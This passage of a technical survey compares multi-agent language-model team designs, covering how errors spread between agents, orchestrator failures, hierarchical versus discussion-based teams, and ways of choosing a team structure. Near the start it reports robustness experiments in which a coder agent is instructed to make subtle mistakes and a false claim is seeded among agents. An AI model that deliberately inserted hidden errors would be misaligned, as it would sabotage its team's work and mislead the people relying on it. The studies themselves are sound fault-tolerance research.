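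| Condition | No remedy | Agents may challenge | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder instructed to make subtle mistakes | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |

Permission to challenge recovered most of the loss without giving any agent more authority. The agents could evidently recognise many of the mistakes but had treated objecting as outside their job. These tests used a faulty coder, so they don't show whether the same permission would help workers correct a leader.

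Inserted mistakes sometimes improved the results. In one case, a Fibonacci function already contained an error. After the researchers added a second, more obvious one, another agent asked for a correction, and the revision fixed both errors.

### How a mistake spreads

A mistake can also spread as agents repeat it to one another. *From Spark to Fire* models a false claim as a contagion. In each round, an agent may pick up the claim from any agent whose messages it reads, with a probability β for each source, called the spread rate. An agent that already relies on the claim drops it with probability δ, the recovery rate. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i relies on the claim, its value in the next round is

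(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)]

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. While few agents rely on the claim, its reach eventually grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βλ per round. It therefore grows early on if

βλ > δ

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that has a 1 wherever one agent reads another's messages and a 0 everywhere else. It measures how much the pattern of links multiplies exposure to a claim each round. In a star of ten agents, the hub can pass a claim to nine workers, who can then all pass it back to the hub. Exposure grows ninefold over two rounds, an average factor of three per round, so λ = 3. In a full mesh of ten agents, every agent reads the nine others, so λ = 9. In a chain of ten where neighbours read each other, no agent reads more than two others, and λ is about 1.9.

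For illustration, suppose agents drop a false claim 30% of the time in each round.

| Ten agents | Largest eigenvalue | Spread rate above which the claim grows |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 3 | 10% |
| Full mesh | 9 | 3.3% |
| Two-way chain | 1.9 | 16% |

In the fitted results, errors saturated the star quickly and built up more slowly in the mesh, although by this rule a claim should take hold most easily there.

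One reason is that the spread rate differed between the star and the mesh. The researchers fitted the model to teams of five, for which λ is 2 in a star and 4 in a mesh. The spread rate per link, β, was 0.67 in the star and 0.37 in the mesh, so βλ was almost equal, at 1.34 and 1.48. Each message may have had more influence in the star because workers there read only the hub's messages, but the fit can't confirm this.

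The starting point matters too. The eigenvalue describes average growth over many rounds, while a hub reaches everyone in one. Putting the fitted rates into the model gives these shares of the team relying on the claim:

| Where the claim starts | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 74% | 91% |
| Worker in a star | 33% | 65% |
| Any agent in a mesh | 49% | 78% |

A star is therefore the fastest of these structures if the hub starts the error and the slowest if a worker does.

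The "claim" used in the fit was a random codeword, so the experiment measured how readily agents repeated a string of characters that they had little reason to reject. This probably explains why the fitted recovery rate was close to zero. With no recovery, any spread satisfies the condition for growth wherever messages can circulate, so the experiment did not really test the threshold. The threshold is also of little use for one-way chains. Their largest eigenvalue is 0 because a claim can't circulate, yet in the fitted chain the codeword still reached 92% of the agents by passing from each to the next.

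A separate experiment tested a more realistic mistake, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in two star-shaped systems, CrewAI and LangGraph. When the mistake started with the coordinator, the infection rate was 100% in both. When it started with a worker, the rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, far below what the fitted model would predict. The model uses the same spread rate for every link in both directions, but a coordinator can ignore a worker's report more easily than a worker can ignore the coordinator's instructions.

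### When the orchestrator is wrong

The orchestrator can therefore catch its workers' mistakes, but it can also pass its own on to all of them. If the worker reading the merger filings gets the amount of debt wrong, the orchestrator may notice that the figure conflicts with the news. If the orchestrator names the wrong company as the buyer, all three workers research the wrong deal, and their reports may still agree perfectly.

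In a smaller test on two systems, Camel and MetaGPT, Huang and colleagues made either the agent that sets the tasks or the agent that writes the code faulty. Faulty task-setters did more harm, but the differences were 4 and 5 points, or only seven or eight of the 164 programming problems. In Camel, one agent gives instructions and another carries them out, and the second agent struggled to recognise bad instructions because its role was to follow them.

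*OrchestraBench* (2026) inserted faults into a chain of arithmetic steps performed by Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a tool failed, the agent always recovered by doing the calculation itself. When the instructions for a step were ambiguous, it reached the right final result in only 9 of 30 runs. An agent can see the error when a tool fails, but it may not know that it has misunderstood its instructions.

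Authority can also make a false claim more persuasive. In one simulated workplace in *EAIR* (2026), a reviewer heard the same false claim from either an intern or a vice-president with power over the reviewer. The claim could lead the reviewer to wrongly blame a supplier.

| Test | Fault at the lower level | Fault at the higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: programming score in Camel | 29.3 | 25.3 |
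| Huang and colleagues: programming score in MetaGPT | 26.8 | 22.0 |
| *From Spark to Fire*: infection rate in CrewAI | 15.9% | 100% |
| *From Spark to Fire*: infection rate in LangGraph | 9.7% | 100% |
| *OrchestraBench*: recovery | 100% (failed tool) | 30% (ambiguous instructions) |
| *EAIR*: supplier wrongly blamed | 1.7% (intern) | 20.0% (vice-president) |

All six comparisons point the same way, but they measure different things. Only the infection rates come close to isolating the effect of position, because they compare the same mistake at the centre and at the edge of the same kind of team. The 18-point gap in *EAIR* is larger than the effect of job titles alone in the experiments with simulated colleagues, perhaps because the superior there had real power over the reviewer.

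Orchestrators also seem to cause most failures in ordinary use. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced failures in four systems, for in-depth research, programming, web browsing and document retrieval. They attributed only 32.4% of the failures to workers and a substantial majority to the orchestrator. The orchestrator makes more of the decisions, and an analyst may also blame it for failing to catch another agent's mistake, so its larger share of failures doesn't mean that it is worse at its job than a worker.

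Zhu and colleagues suggest that orchestrators lose focus as their context fills up. They measured how uncertain an orchestrator was about which of seven workers to call next. The measure, entropy, is 0 bits when it is certain and 2.8 bits when all seven are equally likely. They fitted the entropy after t steps with

H(t) = Ae^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + c ln(t + 1) + H₀

The first term swings up and down, then fades as the orchestrator settles on a way to solve the task. The second keeps growing as worker reports accumulate, and c shows how sensitive the orchestrator is to that growing context. H₀ is the uncertainty that remains regardless of the task. The tests stopped after 20 steps, and the formula can't hold indefinitely because the entropy can't exceed 2.8 bits. Zhu and colleagues also found that models that reason at length often did badly as orchestrators despite doing well on isolated tasks,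 which they attribute to the pressure on context.

A good hierarchy can reduce workers' failures and leave the leader's as the main problem. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) tested teams whose agents act through physical or simulated bodies. A hierarchical system reduced workers' execution failures from 51–65% to 13–21%, and the remaining failures were mostly in assigning tasks and adapting the plan. The hierarchical team succeeded 53.1% of the time when human experts designed its structure, 42.2% when a language model did, and 35.2% when the model had no critic to review its design. The comparison teams succeeded at most 13.5% of the time.

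A leader's mistake becomes harder to correct once other agents have built on it. In *From Spark to Fire*, agents working on a software project had done an average of 1.0 round of contaminated work before a correction at the second step, and 3.9 rounds before a correction at the sixth. By the sixth step, they would have to revise designs and code that were consistent with each other but based on the same mistake.

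This makes the plan a good place for a second approval. If an orchestrator's plan is wrong 20% of the time, and an independent reviewer accepts 30% of bad plans, only 6% of first plans would be wrong and approved. The reviewer would also send back some good plans, but reading one plan takes much less work than redoing a hundred workers' reports. But if the reviewer is a copy of the orchestrator with the same information, it may approve nearly all of the bad plans.

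## Can a team have both a chain of command and real discussion?

A team can have both a chain of command and discussion, but the results depend largely on when members discuss. Kim and colleagues tested hybrid teams in which workers could also message each other. Coordination overhead in these teams reached 515%, and on most benchmarks at least one of the simpler teams did as well or better.

Other designers confine discussion to one part of the work, either before the leader decides, inside a subteam, or in a separate phase. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, report a large gain from separate phases. Their mathematical prover has agents explore on their own before a team checks each promising answer. It solved 78% of 23 hard problems, compared with 57% for a team of four. The evidence for other mixed designs is weaker, mostly because the comparisons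 don't separate the effects of discussion, control and extra computation.

### Discussion before the leader decides

The Virtual Lab is a team of agents modelled on a university research group. Kyle Swanson, James Zou, John Pak and colleagues described it in *Nature* in July 2025 (Stanford University, 2025). In *The Virtual Lab*, an earlier version of the paper, a principal investigator agent leads agents with different scientific backgrounds, such as a chemist and a computer scientist. Another agent acts as a critic, and a human researcher gives high-level feedback.

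The agents work in two kinds of meeting. In a team meeting, they all discuss an agenda. According to lecture slides from Stanford University, the lead agent opens with guidance, the specialists respond, the critic comments, and the lead agent draws the points together and asks further questions. They repeat this for a set number of rounds. In an individual meeting, one agent carries out a specific task. According to Freethink's *Inside the “Virtual Lab” where AIs and humans collaborate*, the lead agent writes the summary and recommendation of a team meeting, while an agent working alone writes its own.

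Every specialist can speak and hear the others' reasons, but the lead agent decides what the meeting concluded. The lead agent also speaks first, so the specialists may defer to its framing instead of forming their own views.

A researcher can also run the same meeting several times and have the lead agent merge the summaries. If an important objection has a 30% chance of coming up in one meeting, it has an 83% chance of coming up in at least one of five independent meetings. The chance would be lower in practice because the meetings share the same agenda and agents. The lead agent could also drop the objection when merging the summaries. Repeating the meeting uses extra computation to produce more opinions, without requiring more discussion within each meeting.

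The researchers asked the Virtual Lab to design nanobodies, small proteins that work like antibodies, against recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The agents combined three existing protein-modelling programs into a procedure and designed 92 nanobodies. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* reports that two of them bound to the spike protein of recent variants in laboratory experiments. Humans wrote only about 1% of the words in the conversations. The result is impressive for a team of agents, but it doesn't show whether the meetings were necessary, because the study didn't compare this team with one that worked differently on the same problem.

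Zou told Freethink that agents representing different kinds of expert did better than one AI or several general "scientist" agents. If so, the different roles must have contributed something, since a team of general scientists also has discussion and extra computation. The roles may have made the agents look at different parts of the problem. The statement doesn't include the size of the difference.

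Zou also called the critic "quite essential" and said that it reduced hallucinations. A team might need a critic partly because the agents don't disagree enough by themselves. An interviewee in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* complained that they were "too agreeable with each other". But a critic objects because it is prompted to, so an objection is only weak evidence that something is wrong. The lead agent still has to judge whether the criticism is right.

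*TianJi* (2026) is a system that looks for physical explanations of atmospheric events. In the first round, its researcher agents search for relevant papers and propose their own hypotheses without debate. They then debate the hypotheses. After each round, a host agent scores the hypotheses on scientific soundness, rationality, novelty and effectiveness. After the debate, a chief scientist agent reviews all the refined hypotheses and chooses the final one.

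All the agents in TianJi share the same information, so the chief scientist can read the arguments behind each hypothesis. Because it speaks last, the researchers can't defer to its choice. They may still defer to the host, which gives scores after every round. A researcher with an unusual but correct hypothesis might abandon it after a low score, and the chief scientist then couldn't choose it. A designer could avoid this by withholding the scores from the researchers until the end.

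### Evaluators in a subteam

Wang, Moriyama and colleagues (2025), in *Talk Structurally, Act Hierarchically*, put several opinions inside a subteam and have a supervisor summarise them. Their system, TalkHier, works in a cycle:

1. A generator writes an answer.
2. The main supervisor passes the answer to an evaluation supervisor.
3. The evaluation supervisor gives each evaluator one criterion to apply.
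4. The evaluators assess the answer separately.
5. The evaluation supervisor summarises their feedback for the main supervisor.
6. The main supervisor accepts the answer or has a revisor improve it, and the cycle repeats up to a fixed limit.

Messages have a set structure. A supervisor's message contains an instruction, the background to the problem and any intermediate output, such as a draft answer. Members' replies leave out the background. Each agent keeps a separate memory of its own exchanges, so it doesn't have to read everyone else's.

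The main comparison used multiple-choice questions from five subjects in MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. TalkHier, running on GPT-4o, scored 88.4%. AgentVerse, an existing hierarchical system, scored 83.7% with the same model. A single GPT-4o scored 70.1%, and a majority vote of seven runs scored 71.2%.

That vote was a weak baseline. Wang, Moriyama and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary at random, to zero, so repeated runs probably gave mostly the same answers and voting could correct little. TalkHier also used 40,000 to 48,300 tokens per question. Split equally among seven voters, 48,300 tokens would give each 6,900, far more than an answer to a multiple-choice question usually takes. OpenAI's o1-preview, a single model that reasons at length before answering, scored 87.6%. This isn't a controlled comparison, because o1-preview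 is a different model from GPT-4o, but it suggests that a single agent could achieve much of the same gain by reasoning more.

The ablations, in which the researchers removed or replaced one part at a time, are more informative. They cover three of the subjects: moral scenarios, college physics and machine learning. The published averages weight these subjects equally, although 895 of the 1,107 questions are about moral scenarios, so the last column below gives averages that weight every question equally.

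| Version | Subjects weighted equally (%) | Questions weighted equally (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full TalkHier | 87.2 | 84.7 |
| Ordinary text messages | 84.4 | 83.3 |
| No supervisor over the evaluators | 81.9 | 83.0 |
| No evaluation team | 76.1 | 74.3 |
| Messages without intermediate outputs | 82.6 | 81.8 |
| Messages without background | 78.3 | 77.2 |
| Messages without either | 82.3 | 79.2 |
| Single agent with tools | 67.3 | 68.9 |

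Removing the whole evaluation team lowered the score by 10 to 11 points. Removing only its supervisor lowered the published average by 5.3 points, but the drop is only 1.7 points when every question counts equally. Accuracy hardly changed on moral scenarios but fell by 10 points on machine learning, which has only 111 questions. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the evaluators, and the supervisor adds a smaller and less certain amount.

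Removing the evaluation team also removes all the computation it used, so the evaluators' contribution isn't purely a benefit of second opinions. Removing one supervisor saves much less computation, which makes that ablation a better test of the supervisor's control.

The results for the messages are harder to interpret, because leaving out the background did more harm than leaving out both the background and the intermediate outputs. A draft may be misleading without context, or the difference may partly reflect random variation. Either way, an agent that doesn't know the problem well enough to judge a draft can't give a very useful second opinion on it.

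TalkHier has less discussion than its name suggests. The evaluators don't read or reply to each other's assessments. If one evaluator finds a fatal error in a physics calculation and the others praise the answer's clarity, the error reaches the revisor only if the evaluation supervisor gives it enough weight in the summary. The main supervisor's standard for accepting an answer is vague, described in phrases such as "ensuring correctness".

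Agents can also have real discussions within subteams, whose boundaries limit how far the discussion spreads. In an experiment called ProgramLab, Lattimer and colleagues had the same ten agents work either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure depended on the task, and choosing it improved performance by up to 13 percentage points.

Splitting ten agents into two teams of five reduces the number of pairs of agents that can talk to each other from 45 to 20. Each agent has less to read, and a bad idea in one team doesn't immediately reach the other, but neither does a useful discovery. The 13-point gain is the largest, so a developer who has to choose the structure in advance should expect a smaller gain on average.

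### Exploring alone, then checking together

Lattimer and colleagues designed their prover around a tradeoff. Agents that work together can improve and check each other's proofs, but they also tend to settle on the same ideas too early. The researchers call such a line of reasoning an "idea basin" because a system that enters it tends to stay there. They found that groupthink, a related concept from the management literature, applies to agents too.

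Suppose only one approach to a problem works, and each of four agents has a 25% chance of choosing it. If they talk first and all adopt the first agent's approach, the team has a 25% chance of working on the right one. If they choose independently, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. The team still has to recognise the correct proof. If a joint check does this 90% of the time, the overall chance of success is 62% if the agents choose independently and 23% if they talk first. Copies of one model often choose the same approach, so the real difference would be smaller unless the system steers them towards alternatives.

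The prover explores alternatives and has a team check each promising answer. The researchers tested it on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, using GPT-6.1 Sol throughout. Independent agents solved 35% of the problems, a team of four solved 57%, and the prover's phased organization solved 78%.

If each system had one attempt at each problem, these percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 solved problems. The phased organization then solved only five more problems than the team of four. Even if it solved every problem the team did, a standard test for paired results would give p = 0.06, so the difference could be due to chance. Its ten-problem lead over the independent agents is much less likely to be due to chance.

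The three scores also don't show what caused the gain. Exploring several approaches and assigning a team to every promising answer probably takes more computation than having four agents work together. Giving both setups the same amount of computation would show whether the four agents could have closed the gap by working longer. Keeping the same exploration but using a single checker would show how much the joint check adds.

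In a related experiment, separate exploration produced a large gain without any discussion. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that independent runs of one agent often got stuck at very different scores, even with considerable extra computation, and that the solutions within a run stayed similar. The remedy is to stop the agent periodically and start several parallel copies, each with the files produced so far but an empty conversation. After a fixed period, the copy with the highest score continues and the others stop.

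Across 13 long research and engineering tasks, this method scored 66.0% higher than a single run and 44.4% higher than choosing the best of several independent runs, with equal computation. These are relative improvements in a rescaled average score, not percentage points. No agent has to persuade another, because an automatic score determines which copy is kept.

Separate exploration and a good method of selection can therefore explain a large gain without debate, and part of the prover's advantage may have come from them too. But this doesn't make the joint check unnecessary, because fork-and-flush needs a task that can be scored automatically, and a mathematical argument in ordinary language may look convincing and still contain a mistake. Discussion is most useful where the team has no reliable score and must find mistakes by reading.

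### A supervisor over a tournament

Google's Co-Scientist combines central control with competition between ideas. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of several agents running on Gemini, Google's language model. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. A supervisor agent interprets the goal and distributes computing resources among specialised agents through a queue of tasks. The agents work asynchronously, so none has to wait for all the others to finish a round.

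Generation agents search the literature and propose hypotheses, partly through a simulated scientific debate. Reflection agents review the hypotheses, and a proximity agent assesses how closely related they are. A ranking agent compares them in a tournament. Evolution agents improve the hypotheses, and a meta-review agent reviews the results as a whole and gives feedback for the next attempts. The scientist can add ideas or feedback at any time.

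The supervisor decides where to spend effort, but the tournament determines which hypotheses rank highest. An unusual hypothesis can therefore rank highly by winning its comparisons, even if most agents don't support it. This could protect a correct minority better than a vote does, provided that the ranking agent can recognise a good hypothesis.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, the system best known from chess. A hypothesis gains points when it wins and loses points when it loses, with larger gains for beating a highly rated opponent. Under the standard formula, hypothesis A has an expected chance of beating hypothesis B of

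1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 76% chance of winning.

Gottweis and colleagues tested whether more computation helped by dividing the hypotheses for each of 203 research goals into ten groups, from earliest to latest. Both the best rating and the average of the top ten rose over time, with no sign of levelling off. On 15 difficult biomedical goals, Co-Scientist's later hypotheses received higher ratings than the best guesses of human experts and the answers of other models from that period.

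These ratings come from automatic comparisons, not experiments. The system also learns from patterns of wins and losses, so later hypotheses may rate higher partly because they better fit the ranking agent's criteria. The comparison with other models doesn't separate the effect of the system's structure from the effect of using more computation. Gottweis and colleagues note that two single reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive while using much less computation and time.

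As a partial check, human experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three single models from 1 (best) to 4 on 11 goals the experts had set. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, at 2.36. If the rankings were random and had no ties, a system's average over 11 goals would typically fall about 0.34 from 2.5, so Co-Scientist's lead could easily be due to chance. The experts also gave it the highest ratings for novelty and impact, 3.64 and 3.09 out of 5.

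Laboratory experiments supported several of Co-Scientist's ideas. Oncologists chose five drugs from 30 top-ranked suggestions for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and three of the five inhibited cancer cells. In a second test, the system had to find drugs that had no prior laboratory evidence for this use. Experts picked three, and one worked in several types of cancer cell. Co-Scientist also proposed in two days how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species. Researchers had already discovered the same mechanism but hadn't yet published it.

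The experiments show that the complete system, guided by scientists, could produce useful hypotheses, but we need the ablations to learn which parts mattered. Gottweis and colleagues report that having the ranking agent debate hypotheses improved the rankings and reduced its bias towards answers in certain positions. They also report that refinement by the evolution agent substantially improved quality, and that web search kept the reflection agent from accepting ideas that only seemed new and plausible.

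The debate result is evidence that considering opposing arguments helps with selection. It is weaker evidence that discussion between independent agents helps, because one model can write both sides of a debate from a single prompt. None of these three ablations removes the supervisor, so they don't show how much central control contributes.

### How the designs fare on the four conditions

The table applies the four conditions for deliberation under a leader to the way each system works.

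| System | Do agents form views before the leader's? | Do they see each other's reasons? | Can a correct minority prevail? | Can agents correct the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Lab | No, the lead agent opens the team meeting | Yes, in team meetings | If the lead agent adopts its view | The critic can object, but the lead agent writes the summary |
| TianJi | Yes, in the first round | Yes | If the chief scientist chooses its hypothesis | Not after the final choice |
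| TalkHier | Evaluators judge separately, but work from a supervisor's brief | No, they send feedback to a supervisor | If its point survives the summary | Members can reply, but the supervisor decides |
| Co-Scientist | Yes, the supervisor doesn't propose a hypothesis | Partly, through reviews and feedback | Yes, by winning comparisons | The human scientist can correct the goal |
| Lattimer and colleagues' prover | Yes, during separate exploration | When a team checks an answer | Yes, if its answer passes the check | The scores don't show this |

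These entries describe opportunities, not measured behaviour. TianJi's researchers can defend an unpopular hypothesis, for example, but may give it up anyway.

Correcting the leader is the hardest condition for all of these designs to meet. The agents mostly discuss answers and hypotheses, but the leader's earlier instructions determine what they discuss. If Co-Scientist's supervisor misinterprets the research goal, even a fair tournament will select the best answer to the wrong question. The human scientist may notice, but only after reading the results. In TalkHier, the supervisor also supplies the background that the evaluators use to judge an answer.

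A merger team could meet all four conditions with a few changes. One worker would first compare the orchestrator's plan with the user's original request. The workers would then write separate assessments and exchange the facts behind them. If the filings worker alone objected because of a loan clause, the orchestrator would have to read the clause before overruling the objection. The orchestrator would still have the final say, but it couldn't decide by counting opinions or leave the objection out of the summary. These changes would require extra calls, and their benefit would depend on whether the orchestrator could understand the clause.

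### Discussion, control or extra computation

The comparisons for the Virtual Lab, Co-Scientist and the prover don't separate the effects of discussion, control and computation. Some simpler experiments come closer, but each tests only part of a mixed design.

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents that had no leader or set roles and exchanged findings through a shared folder while they worked. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, a communicating team matched the success rate of four times as many independent agents. On a task of packing irregular shapes, four communicating agents scored 0.922, compared with 0.893 for the best of four independent ones. They also produced a working program for recognising handwritten digits in 1,957 bytes, while the best independent agent needed 3,160.

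Sharing helped because one agent's discovery could save the others from searching for it. Park and colleagues found that independent agents could do better when computation was limited or when there was no clear measure of progress. In those cases, agents that share may spend too much of their budget reading or all follow an idea that only looks promising. This finding fits the prover's order of phases, in which agents share an answer once there is something worth checking.

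Shared folders and fork-and-flush both let agents build on useful results, though the first benefits from communication and the second from keeping copies apart. In fork-and-flush, every new copy inherits the last winner's files but not the conversation that led to them, which also frees it from an old line of reasoning.

Another experiment shows that discussion can add something beyond a leader's choice between answers. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) studied teams that had learned from practice problems how to organise their roles, phases of conversation and flow of information. The teams averaged 66.7% on five mathematics and physics benchmarks. Their strongest member scored 48.8% alone and 58.7% when given as much computation as the team.

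A selector that always chose a correct answer when any member had given one independently would have scored 59.0%, which is the most a leader can score by only picking from its workers' separate answers. The team exceeded this by 7.7 points on average, so the agents must have reached some correct answers together that none had found alone. Extra computation for the strongest member doesn't explain the gain either. The gain could still come from either the exchange of reasons or the organisation of the conversation, because the teams had both.

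The gain over the strongest member varied between benchmarks. Across eight of them, it tended to be larger where teams were better at telling correct reasoning from incorrect (a rank correlation of 0.90). The exact figure is uncertain with only eight benchmarks, but the relationship makes sense, because a team can't keep a correct idea if its members don't recognise it.

Control can have no effect if it exists only in an agent's job description. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) kept the working procedure fixed and changed which agent was accountable for the result. In ablations repeated three times, this change mattered only when the procedure sent the work through the accountable agent, and even then the effect came from changing which model did the work. Making a strong model responsible for a report therefore helps little if a weaker model writes it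 and the strong one never handles it.

| Comparison | Discussion | Control | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork-and-flush against the best of several independent runs | None | An automatic score selects which copy continues | Equal | 44.4% higher rescaled score |
| Four communicating agents against four independent ones | Through a shared folder | No leader | Same number of agents | 0.922 against 0.893 on packing |
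| Self-organizing team against its strongest member | Yes | Learned roles and phases | Matched | 66.7% against 58.7% |
| TalkHier with and without a supervisor over its evaluators | No direct discussion in either | One supervisor more | Slightly more with the supervisor | 1.7 to 5.3 points higher |

Products that let a lead agent start subagents often add control and computation but little discussion. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared such teams with single agents on Vibe Code Bench, a programming benchmark. It used GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at medium and maximum reasoning effort.

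The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only one of the four comparisons, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort, showed a statistically significant difference in score. Even if teams made no difference, four independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 19% chance of producing at least one such result. Vals AI recommends that developers consider spending the extra money on more reasoning by a single agent instead.

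## Should the structure be fixed, chosen for each task, or learned?

A designer can fix a team's structure once, use a rule to choose one for each task, or train an orchestrator to choose one. No structure has performed best on every kind of task, so a fixed one will sometimes suit the task poorly. Rules can avoid the worst mismatches on familiar tasks, such as putting a team on a short chain of dependent steps. Training can teach an orchestrator when to start workers and when to stop, but it requires tasks with results that can be scored, and there is little evidence that what the orchestrator learns carries over to other tasks.

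### Choosing by rule

MDAgents, a system from 2024, sends easy medical questions to one agent and hard ones to a team. This avoids running a team on easy questions, but the system has to estimate each question's difficulty before any agent has worked on it. A question about a rare disease with ordinary symptoms can look easy, and a single agent might then miss the disease.

Kim and colleagues base their recommendations on how well a single agent does and how many tools the task involves.

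| Type of task | Tools | Single agent's success rate | Recommended arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4 | 57% | Single agent |
| Analysis | 5 | 35% | Centralized team |
| Work with many tools | 16 | 63% | Decentralized team |

The figures match the results on PlanCraft, Finance Agent and Workbench, so each recommendation largely restates one benchmark's result. The last recommendation also conflicts with the paper's own 45% threshold for when teams stop helping.

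That threshold is where their regression predicts that adding agents has no effect. It lies 0.040/0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above the average single-agent score. The 95% confidence interval for 0.040 is −0.074 to 0.155, so even if 0.236 is exact, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. Kim and colleagues report that the threshold held for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Yet single agents averaged only 34% on Terminal-Bench, and all three kinds of team whose agents communicate averaged less.

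The regression leaves out whether a task has parts that can run in parallel, which may be the most important feature. Kim and colleagues give Finance Agent and PlanCraft almost the same complexity score, 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet a centralized team did much better than a single agent on Finance Agent and much worse on PlanCraft. A developer can check for parallel parts by listing the steps and marking those that need another step's result. In the merger job, agents can research the news and the filings at the same time, but judging the price requires both sets of findings.

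### What the 87% means

Kim and colleagues repeatedly fitted a regression to four fifths of their data and used it to predict the rest. They report that it picked the best of five arrangements for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a regression that used only the model's general ability and the 20% expected from choosing at random.

The held-out cases came from benchmarks that had already been used to fit the formula, with other models or arrangements. Each of the six benchmarks also has a different number of tools, so the tool count can identify the benchmark. The formula may reflect little more than the fact that PlanCraft suits a single agent and Finance Agent suits a team. A simple table of the best arrangement for each benchmark might predict nearly as well.

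Kim and colleagues' formula had trouble predicting scores on a benchmark when they used only data from the other benchmarks. They conclude that it is suited to choosing a structure within known kinds of task. A developer with a new kind of task, such as reviewing contracts, can't expect the formula to be right 87% of the time. Trying a single agent and one or two kinds of team on a sample of contracts would be safer.

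### Settings between central and local control

A designer can combine centralized and decentralized structures in one system. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) varies how much control a coordinator hands over. The coordinator splits a request into units and sends each one to a centralized or a decentralized branch. In the centralized branch, a controller plans the work, picks workers and reviews their results. In the decentralized branch, the agent holding a unit decides whether to do it, split it further or forward it to another agent.

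The coordinator has two settings: the size of the units, which are either small ("atomic") or larger subtasks, and the probability q that a unit goes to the decentralized branch. Peng and colleagues combine the two in one number, d:

- At d = 0, the whole request goes to the centralized branch without any splitting.
- Above 0 and up to 0.5, the units are small and q = 2d.
- Between 0.5 and 1, the units are subtasks and q = 2d − 1.
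- At d = 1, the whole request goes to the decentralized branch.

They tested 15 values of d on five sets of reasoning questions, with the same model (Qwen3-Next-80B) and the same five agents. The agents had kept experience from practice questions in BBH, one of the five sets. For MMLU-Pro, the researchers also tried agents with experience from MMLU-Pro itself. The table gives average accuracy in percent over two or three runs.

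| Questions | Whole request, centralized | Small units, nearly all centralized | Best setting in between | Whole request, decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 21.7 | 75.0 | 88.7 (subtasks, q ≈ 100%) | 95.3 |
| AIME | 61.9 | 60.0 | 66.7 (subtasks, q = 20%) | 48.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, BBH experience | 66.2 | 82.4 | 85.6 (small units, q = 100%) | 84.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, own experience | 70.5 | 83.9 | 84.8 (small units, q = 50%, or subtasks, q ≈ 0%) | 64.3 |
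| RBench-T | 55.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 (subtasks, q ≈ 0%) | 55.4 |
| SMFR | 24.3 | 41.1 | 41.1 (small units, q ≈ 0%) | 4.2 |

No single setting was best in all six rows. Intermediate settings were best in five of them, but this doesn't mean that mixing central and local control helps, because most of these settings sent nearly every unit to the same branch. Only the best setting for AIME and one of the two that tied for best on MMLU-Pro really mixed the two kinds of control.

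Splitting the request seems to matter more. In the table's second column of scores, only one unit in 5,000 goes to the decentralized branch, so the main difference from the first column is that the coordinator splits the request and combines the answers. Accuracy rose by 53 points on BBH and by 7 to 17 points in every other row except AIME. Some of the gain may come from how the coordinator combines answers. The first column's BBH score, 21.7%, is so far below the others that answer formatting could be partly responsible.

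The comparison also favours the middle because 13 of the settings are there and only two are at the extremes. The best of 13 noisy scores will often beat the better of two even if the settings make no difference. The scores suggest that the AIME test had 90 problems, which would make the lead there about four problems.

Unit size had a clearer effect on consistency. In all six rows, the variance in scores between runs was 1.1 to 4.0 times as high with subtasks as with small units. A larger unit leaves more decisions to the agents that receive it, so small early differences between runs can grow more.

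### How an orchestrator learns to choose agents

An orchestrator can also learn from experience which agent to use next. In Puppeteer, the system that Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025) present in *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, it works like this:

1. The orchestrator reads the task and everything the agents have produced so far.
2. It picks an agent from a pool. Each agent combines a model, a way of reasoning, such as criticising or summarising, and possibly tools. One agent's only function is to end the run.
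3. The chosen agent works, and its output joins the record that the orchestrator reads next.
4. After at most four steps by default, the system combines the outputs by majority vote and receives a score.

The orchestrator can also explore up to three paths in parallel. Its reward depends on both the quality of the answer and the cost of reaching it. If r is the score for the answer and T is the last step, the reward counted from step t is

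R_T = r − λC_T at the end, and R_t = γR_(t+1) − λC_t before it

where C_t = F log(1 + t/φ) is the cost of step t. F scales with the computation used, φ is the maximum number of steps, λ sets how much cost matters (0.1 by default) and γ slightly discounts later rewards (0.99). With F = 1 and φ = 4, a correct answer earns 0.93 after two steps and 0.79 after four. A wrong answer after two steps earns −0.06. The orchestrator therefore has a reason to stop early, but a much stronger reason to be right.

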